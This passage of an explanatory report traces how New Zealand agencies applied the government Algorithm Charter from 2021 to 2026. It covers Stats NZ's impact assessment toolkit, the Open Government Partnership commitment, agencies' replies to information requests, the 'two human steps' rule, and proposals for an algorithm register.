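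Officials told the minister that they supported the review's findings and were working out a phased approach, though Stats NZ withheld part of this passage from the public. RNZ reported that the reviewers had nothing to suggest for people who wanted to challenge an algorithm's results. This was a little unfair, since the proposed oversight body would have taken some complaints.

Scott had also asked for Stats NZ's "maturity assessment", a check of its own practice against the Charter. In September 2021 Stats NZ had told the minister it planned to publish the findings in early 2022, partly to help other agencies. By September 2022 it had tried a draft on two internal case studies, but the project had only just resumed. Stats NZ had cancelled a workshop on fixing the gaps because of a COVID-19 lockdown, and other work had then taken priority.

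Stats NZ withheld the case studies but released the draft framework. It is a checklist of nearly thirty questions, grouped by commitment, with columns for what Stats NZ has done, links to the evidence and any gaps. Although the framework's name refers to maturity, it does not define maturity levels.

The checklist is more demanding than the Charter in places. For example, the Charter requires a contact point for public inquiries, while the checklist also covers whether people can find it and whether Stats NZ dealt with their complaints properly. If Stats NZ had completed and published the checklist, outsiders could have checked whether the agency was keeping the promises it wrote into the Charter. In September 2022 Stats NZ still intended to publish a report on the results.

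### A commitment to the Open Government Partnership

The government next promised action through the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments publish action plans for independent reviewers to assess. New Zealand's fourth plan, from December 2022, included a commitment to support agencies in applying the Charter. The Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use* lists three milestones:

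- a community of practice by June 2023
- a plan for the review's high-priority recommendations by December 2023
- tools and guidance for signatories by December 2024.

The milestones didn't mention a register, an oversight body or audits. Twelve civil society groups had proposed commitments that September. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Action Plan Review* (2023), the government's commitment on algorithms addressed the subject of one of these proposals less ambitiously. The partnership's reviewers also found the intended outputs unclear. They suggested giving the Chief Data Steward power to enforce the Charter across government, and having agencies publish catalogues of their algorithms.

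Stats NZ published its phased plan in December 2023, two years after the Year 1 Review. A lack of resources limited its consultation on the plan and its work on some of the recommendations, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* (2025).

### The Community of Practice

The Community of Practice held five meetings between June 2023 and July 2024. Its rules are in the New Zealand Government's *Terms of Reference* (2023). Any government employee interested in the subject can join, whether or not their agency has signed the charter, and outsiders may be invited to meetings. A committee of four to six members from at least four agencies sets the agenda, and Stats NZ acts as secretariat. The group meets at least quarterly and has an online forum for use between meetings.

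The group addresses the complaint about isolation, because an official who isn't sure whether a set of business rules falls under the Charter can now ask someone who has faced the same question. But the terms of reference rule out using the group to "get approval or formally consult", so it can't settle a dispute over a risk rating. It also adds little to transparency, because its forum is for members only and johnielb found no public updates on its work after September 2023.

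### The impact assessment toolkit

Stats NZ released the Algorithm Impact Assessment toolkit in December 2023. Frith Tweedie of the consultancy Simply Privacy designed it. It consists of a threshold assessment, a questionnaire, a report template and the *Algorithm impact assessment user guide*, which explains how the parts fit together.

An agency starts with the **threshold assessment**, a short set of screening questions to answer when planning a new or different algorithm. This assessment replaces the risk matrix. The main question is whether the algorithm is likely to automate, aid, replace or inform a decision with a "material impact" on individuals, communities or other groups. An impact is material if it could reasonably be expected to affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services in a real and potentially harmful way. Staff also consider whether the algorithm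 uses sensitive personal information or any form of AI likely to have such an impact.

They are supposed to discuss the answers with colleagues from privacy, legal and risk teams. A single "Yes" or "Unsure" leads to the full assessment.

The guide shows that a program's impact depends on context. A program that turns handwriting into text for an archive probably has no material impact. The same program might have one if it read application forms for a government service, because people whose handwriting it misread could be turned down.

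The threshold assessment makes it harder than the matrix did to argue that the Charter is optional for the hypothetical program that holds suspicious applications for emergency rent grants. A hold plainly affects access to a critical service, likelihood is only one of several factors to weigh, and disagreement within the team would point to "Unsure". A manager could still argue that any harm was highly unlikely, which under the guide counts as a reason to call an impact immaterial.

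The **questionnaire** comes next. Its twelve sections cover the project and its overall risks, governance and human oversight, partnership with Māori, data, privacy, unfair outcomes, development and monitoring, security, community engagement and transparency. The guide recommends a mixed team, which might include data scientists, lawyers, Māori data sovereignty experts and the staff who will use the algorithm. For the rent program, the team could examine whether the score delays some groups more than others, and who can release a hold. The team may need to update its answers as the design changes, and may have to do a separate privacy assessment.

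The team then writes a report summarising the main risks and the controls on them. Senior decision-makers use it to decide whether to go ahead, and take responsibility for the result. Completing the process doesn't in itself make an algorithm acceptable.

The **user guide** supports the team throughout with explanations, case studies and ways to reduce risks.

### What the toolkit solved

The toolkit addresses the complaint that the matrix was too crude, and largely clarifies what the Charter covers. The material impact test includes policy decisions, which some agencies had been unsure about counting, and the guide makes clear that not every business rule needs a full assessment. But like the matrix, the toolkit misses tools aimed at the natural environment.

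The guide is less helpful on bias and partnership. It has a section on each, but as johnielb points out, it relies on the Ministry of Social Development's Model Development Lifecycle for technical matters such as defining accuracy. johnielb also notes that Stats NZ doesn't credit any Māori data experts in its acknowledgements with feedback on the toolkit. If every project team followed the advice to include such experts, the few people available would get even more requests.

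The complaint about self-rating still applies. Discussing an algorithm with the agency's lawyers may catch honest mistakes, but the lawyers work for the agency that wants to use it. Agencies can also choose how much of the toolkit to adopt, so two agencies can still judge similar algorithms by different methods. Under the guide, the report is a record for decision-makers, while Canada's directive requires agencies to publish their impact assessments.

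### The proposals left over

In August 2025 the Open Government Partnership rated completion of New Zealand's commitment on algorithms as "substantial" and its early results as "moderate", crediting the toolkit and the Community of Practice. It also recorded that Stats NZ knew of no agency that had published a completed assessment. Only three of the eight commitments in New Zealand's plan, including the one on algorithms, were complete or substantially complete. In *Comments Received*, written for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Ecclestone (2025) called the plan the country's worst-performing so far. The government's cuts to agency budgets after the 2023 election slowed work on several commitments, including this one.

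The rating mainly shows that Stats NZ met the milestones, which left out the proposals most likely to expose an agency that wasn't keeping its promises. johnielb sorted the Year 1 Review's proposals into seven groups and found only two complete: the risk assessment tools and the Community of Practice. The reviewers had scored both as easier than a register, an oversight body or audits. The register later became part of the government's plans for AI, but johnielb found no public sign that officials had considered an oversight body.

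## What signatories could show when asked, 2024 to 2026

On 3 April 2024 a master's student at the University of Auckland wrote to signatories for a research paper on what they had done to keep their promises. The student used the Official Information Act 1982, under which agencies must release information they hold unless a listed ground for refusal applies. Each agency received the same request, for any reports or materials that:

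1. set out how and when it had met, or would meet, the transparency and partnership commitments
2. explained how algorithms informed its decisions
3. showed how it built a te ao Māori perspective into its algorithms
4. showed how it consulted people with an interest in algorithms, including Māori
5. described how it identified and managed bias
6. showed how it peer reviewed algorithms for unintended consequences and acted on the results
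7. named its contact for public inquiries about algorithms, along with any internal policies or rules on these subjects.

The questions follow the Charter's wording closely, so an agency that had applied the commitments to even one algorithm should have had some information to send. But the student didn't ask for ratings on the risk matrix. An agency that had rated all its algorithms low risk could hold no information on most of these points without having broken its commitments under the Charter.

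### The replies

The earliest published replies came in April from the Education Review Office, Te Puni Kōkiri (the Ministry of Māori Development, 2024) and Te Hiringa Mahara (2024). In May the student heard from the Ministry for the Environment (2024), the Ministry of Transport (2024), the Ministry for Pacific Peoples (2024), the Social Wellbeing Agency (2024), ACC (2024), the New Zealand Defence Force (2024) and the Ministry of Social Development (2024). The Public Service Commission also answered questions about the Charter that year.

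| Signatory | Algorithms it described | What it supplied | Contact for public inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | Tools for handling claims | Seven public documents and an internal AI policy | None named |
| New Zealand Defence Force | None yet; still identifying them | Written answers | Its ministerial office |
| Education Review Office | Uses none | Nothing held | General address |
| Ministry for the Environment | Models that councils use for zoning | Written answers | Promised for later |
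| Ministry for Pacific Peoples | None described | Nothing held | Promised for later |
| Public Service Commission | Uses none | Nothing held | General address |
| Ministry of Social Development | Youth Service referrals, child support payments | Links and three sets of guidance | None appointed |
| Social Wellbeing Agency | A tool for targeting flood support | Internal papers | Its analytics manager |
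| Te Hiringa Mahara | None for decisions; code for analysing data | Its signed copy of the Charter | A named director |
| Te Puni Kōkiri | None described | Nothing held | None named |
| Ministry of Transport | Transport modelling only | A memo from February 2020 | None named |

Land Information New Zealand released a reply to a similarly worded request. The agency says the reply covers its current procedure and its future approach to algorithms.

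An agency that uses no algorithms hasn't failed if it has nothing to send. The Public Service Commission looked for possible uses of algorithms, found none, and signed in 2021 so that the public service would take a consistent approach.

Te Puni Kōkiri gave a less convincing reason. It told the student that its data came from other sources, such as Stats NZ's Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database that links people's records from across government. It said it didn't use the risk matrix in its publications because Stats NZ's own Charter standards cover that data. But the matrix rates decisions, and Stats NZ can check the quality of the data without knowing what advice Te Puni Kōkiri will base on it or who could lose out if the analysis is wrong.

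The Ministry for the Environment refused the whole request, saying it held no relevant documents, but still answered every question. It had no catalogue of its algorithms but expected to start one that month and publish it. None of the algorithms it had identified focused on individuals, but councils used some of its models to decide zoning, which determines what people can build on their land. A faulty model could therefore cost landowners a good deal of money, even if it didn't score individuals. The ministry said it considered the effects on individuals when it produced these models.

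The ministry also wrongly told the student that the Charter requires a detailed engagement plan for each algorithm. It sat on the steering group that was helping several agencies improve their practice, so the mistake suggests that even well-placed officials were unsure what they had promised.

Two of the launch signatories had barely begun. Almost four years after it signed, the New Zealand Defence Force was "in the early stages" of identifying algorithms that might need special controls. Its policy on algorithms wasn't developed enough for it to plan consultation or assess safeguards. The Ministry for Pacific Peoples was fixing problems an audit had found in its record keeping. It would write a plan for the Charter afterwards, under a timetable that ran until 2025, five years after signing.

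ACC and the Ministry of Social Development had much more to show, since both run algorithms that affect many people. ACC listed eight documents and said they were everything it had on the subject. Seven were already public, four of them media releases, and none was a peer review of an algorithm. But the list left out the privacy assessment that ACC had released in 2018 for its claims approval system.

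ACC said that many of the Charter's objectives "are or will be embedded" in its processes instead of appearing in particular reports. It pointed to a Māori Data Governance Group and to legal and privacy teams that review all its information projects. The phrase "are or will be" doesn't show which objectives ACC had already embedded and which it was still planning to.

The eighth document, ACC's generative AI policy, has more practical detail. Staff may not use the technology for client care or enter personal or health information into it. An ethics panel must review every structured use before it begins. The copy ACC sent was three months past its review date.

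The Ministry of Social Development took the request to be about "complex algorithms", the focus of its work on the Charter. That is narrower than the Charter, which doesn't sort algorithms by complexity. Still, the ministry sent the most useful material of any agency. In its guidance on discrimination, it tells privacy advisers to ask whether a proposal would treat comparable people differently, whether the difference rests on a prohibited ground such as race or age, and whether anyone would suffer a material disadvantage.

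The guidance uses a real example, the Service Effectiveness Model, which placed some people on benefits in more intensive services. Those services impose more obligations, so people in them are at greater risk of missing one and having their benefit cut. The ministry judged this disadvantage "relatively minor", partly because case managers have discretion over sanctions and clients get a chance to comply first. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the risk was small, but comparing sanction rates for similar clients inside and outside the intensive services would be a better test. The ministry had stopped using the model in 2020, when COVID-19 brought a surge in benefit applications.

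Appointing a contact for questions about algorithms should have been the easiest promise to keep, since an agency only had to choose someone and publish an address. Only Te Hiringa Mahara and the Social Wellbeing Agency directed the student to a specific person, and Te Hiringa Mahara doesn't use algorithms to make decisions. The Ministry of Social Development, which automates some of its decisions, admitted that it hadn't appointed anyone.

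### Agencies without a published reply

Corrections, Oranga Tamariki, Police and Inland Revenue all signed the charter, but any replies they sent to the April 2024 request are hard to find. This doesn't mean they ignored it, because agencies don't have to publish their replies and the student may not have written to all four.

Inland Revenue's page *Our use of AI*, last updated in May 2025, lists the Charter among the obligations that guide the department. Inland Revenue uses machine learning for predictive modelling and to support decisions, including about the risk that people won't comply with tax rules. The department says people oversee and decide everything that follows from these algorithms. The page doesn't name any of the algorithms, so a taxpayer can't check that assurance against a particular case. It suggests that anyone who wants to know more make an information request.

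The answer to such a request can depend heavily on its wording. In November 2025 a BusinessDesk journalist asked Corrections for a list of projects since 2023 involving AI, automation, or "predictive analytics or decision-support algorithms". The journalist and the department then narrowed the request to AI tools and software that Corrections was using or planned to introduce. The Department of Corrections (2026) named only Microsoft's Copilot in its reply, listing a free chat version for staff and a 30-person trial of the paid version.

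RoC*RoI, the department's long-standing risk score, doesn't appear in the reply, possibly because the original question was about recent projects and Corrections may not regard a statistical formula as AI. But someone who knew only this reply would think a chatbot was the department's main use of such technology.

### The "two human steps" rule

The Social Wellbeing Agency analyses data to help other agencies decide where help is needed. One of the papers it released describes a conversation with two Stats NZ officials. Agency staff had hoped the officials would explain which algorithms the Charter covered, but their advice was "much more limited than anticipated". The officials couldn't say what was in or out of scope, and stressed that each signatory could decide how and where to apply the Charter. They offered to arrange meetings between agencies, help find experts and develop material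 for explaining algorithms to the public.

The agency's staff then recommended their own rule, that the Charter need not be formally applied when there were "two human steps" between an algorithm and a decision. In most of the agency's work, one person interprets an algorithm's results and writes a report, and another reads the report and decides. The staff argued that the Charter is about "decisions made using algorithms", and that a decision reached this way hardly counts as one. The agency's letter to the student doesn't mention adopting the recommendation.

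The phrase comes from a sentence in the Charter in which signatories acknowledge that such decisions affect people. In the text on data.govt.nz, they then promise to assess "decisions informed by our algorithms". The commitments on transparency and human oversight also refer to decisions that algorithms inform. A model still informs a decision if the manager who makes it has only read an analyst's summary. Signatories also promise to explain the role of humans in these decisions, which suggests that human involvement does not put a decision outside the Charter.

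The rule has a sensible basis, because the Charter lets agencies leave out most routine business rules, and a research model whose results reach a minister through an analyst's report will often be low risk. The agency could have rated its work on the matrix and, in most cases, reached the same result. But staff applying the rule only have to count people, so they don't have to consider what could go wrong and for whom, as they would when rating an algorithm.

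Suppose a Corrections officer includes someone's RoC*RoI score in a report to the Parole Board, and the board reads the report and refuses parole. The rule would exempt RoC*RoI because two human steps separate the score from the decision. Yet RoC*RoI is one of the high-profile algorithms on which, according to the same internal paper, the Charter's success would probably depend. The staff proposed the rule only for their own agency, where the stakes are usually lower, and it wouldn't be safe for other agencies to copy it.

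It may not even exempt the agency's main example, a data explorer that the agency built after floods and a cyclone hit the North Island in early 2023. The explorer combined maps of flooding and silt with information on how well communities had been doing beforehand. Decision-makers could use it to see where need was likely to be greatest, and could change the weight given to each factor. If an official used the explorer directly and then decided where to send help, that official would be the only human step. The agency offered the explorer as an example of applying the Charter, which seems right, though its letter describes the tool's design and does not describe a peer review or a check for bias.

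The staff also recommended keeping the Charter's commitments through the Data Protection and Use Policy, which is more detailed and broader in scope. According to the paper, several other agencies were already doing this. A plan for a regional data project shows what the policy can achieve. Staff would publish their methods and code, have colleagues review the code, and design the product with people from the regions. The policy's principles, as the plan applies them, don't provide a way to challenge a decision, which matters little for a public data tool but would matter for an algorithm that affects someone's benefit.

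The letter to the student also has a table of the Charter commitments the agency upholds. It lists five of the six, leaving out privacy, ethics and human rights, which includes regular peer review. This could be a mistake, since the project plan provides for review.

### A search of signatories' websites

In December 2025 johnielb searched each signatory's website for the word "algorithm", a method that didn't depend on agencies' replies. The search found one agency-wide stocktake written by the agency itself, the Ministry of Justice. johnielb is Johniel Bocacao, who was completing a master's degree in AI at Victoria University of Wellington. In the resulting thesis, *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (2026), Bocacao thanks "my compassionate team" at ACC, and so had apparently worked for one of the signatories.

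A keyword search can miss a lot, because an agency might call its algorithm a model, a risk score or an automated process, or publish the details in a scanned document that a search engine can't read. The result also depends on what counts as a stocktake. Police published one in 2021 that covers many more algorithms than the Justice page. Bocacao may have left it out because consultants wrote it. Counting it would bring the total to two, still very few for 29 signatories.

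The search is better evidence about the Ministry for the Environment's promised catalogue. A page listing a ministry's algorithms would almost certainly use the word "algorithm", so the catalogue probably wasn't online about nineteen months after work on it was due to start.

Bocacao also found that no agency had published an algorithm impact assessment two years after Stats NZ released the toolkit, which agrees with what Stats NZ had told the Open Government Partnership. Bocacao wrote that agencies introducing AI tools had carried out only privacy assessments, but a website search can't establish this, because an agency may have completed an algorithm impact assessment without publishing it.

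Bocacao thinks a public list would take little extra work, since agencies had already described their algorithms for the government's 2018 report and their AI for a cross-agency survey in 2024. That may be true of agencies that have kept those descriptions up to date, but it seems less likely for the Defence Force, which was still working out what it had. Because the 2024 survey was about AI, agencies could have answered it fully without looking for their simpler algorithms.

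### New rules for AI, and calls to change the Charter

By 2025 most new government guidance was about AI. The main document is the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework* (2025), which applies to every form of AI in the public service. No chief executive has to sign it, so it also covers departments that didn't sign the Charter, such as Customs. But it isn't binding either, and agencies are only "encouraged" to follow it.

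The Framework is more specific than the Charter on transparency. Agencies should disclose when they use AI, how they developed it and how it affects outcomes, as far as is relevant and appropriate. They should also enable people to understand how an AI system reached a result that affects them. The Framework is weaker on partnership with Māori, because it lists the Treaty among relevant laws and agreements but none of its five principles, which draw on the OECD's, calls for a te ao Māori perspective.

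The Framework also covers a narrower range of technology than the Charter because it uses the OECD's definition of AI, a system that "infers" from its input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. The Justice program that applies set criteria to select debtors for attachment orders probably doesn't meet that definition, though it can lead to deductions from someone's pay. An agency that switched its attention from the Charter to the Framework could stop reporting on tools like this without breaking any rule.

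*The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, an article on Bocacao's website, argues that the Framework is really a strategy, with little on how to carry it out. Separate guidance on generative AI is supposed to supply the practical detail, but according to the article, that guidance makes too little use of the good practice in the Charter and doesn't mention the Treaty.

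Campaigners asked the Ministry of Education, another signatory, for records of how it had used AI in writing the draft school curriculum. According to Emily Writes' *The Ministry of Education is using so much AI*, the ministry found the request too broad, so the campaigners narrowed it to one subject, three school years and a single month in 2025. After a 30-working-day extension, the ministry refused because finding the answer would take too much collation or research. The campaigners complained to the Ombudsman. This is the campaigners' own account, and the request wasn't about the Charter, but the case points to a weakness in relying on information requests instead of disclosure in advance, because an agency that uses a technology heavily without keeping track has stronger grounds for refusing to answer.

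A register would avoid much of this. johnielb reports that the Government Chief Digital Officer has committed to a central register of AI by 2027. It could serve as the algorithm register proposed in the Year 1 Review if it covers enough, but a register limited to AI could leave out most of what the Justice page describes. The people in charge of it may also change. In mid-2026 interest.co.nz's *Unpacking AI* reported that the government planned to change its digital agency after a damning report on the country's slow progress with AI.

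Bocacao proposes a register that would record where, when and why an agency uses each algorithm, along with the agency's answers to the toolkit's threshold assessment. If an algorithm could have a material impact, its entry would also record who last peer reviewed it, when, and what the agency did as a result. Agencies could publish these entries on data.govt.nz, which runs on the same software as the Canadian government's site for impact assessments. Bocacao argues that nobody would have to enforce this, because an agency with no entries would look badly run. That pressure would work best on agencies that people already watch, such as Police, and less well on those whose algorithms nobody suspects.

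Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, has developed a Māori AI governance model and, johnielb reports, called for an urgent overhaul of the Charter to match it. This could involve much more than clearer wording for the partnership commitment, because the Charter expressly excludes Māori data sovereignty. A version that gave Māori authority over data about them would have to reverse that exclusion. Bocacao applies the same thinking to the impact assessment toolkit, where a question about storing data overseas could also cover Māori interests in keeping it in New Zealand.

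Bocacao would go further and stop treating the Charter as a separate document. Its commitments on partnership and people would move into an enforceable version of the Data Protection and Use Policy, and the more technical ones into a new government manual on AI. The case for this is that agencies already face overlapping sets of principles, and that the law already requires much of what the Charter commits them to. The main risk is that the Charter's broad scope could be lost, since a manual about AI would have to cover simple scoring rules as well to preserve it.

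In June 2026 data.govt.nz still listed the Charter's 2020 commitments, with no notice of a revision or replacement. But officials had last reviewed the page three years earlier, so it is weak evidence of what they had decided since.
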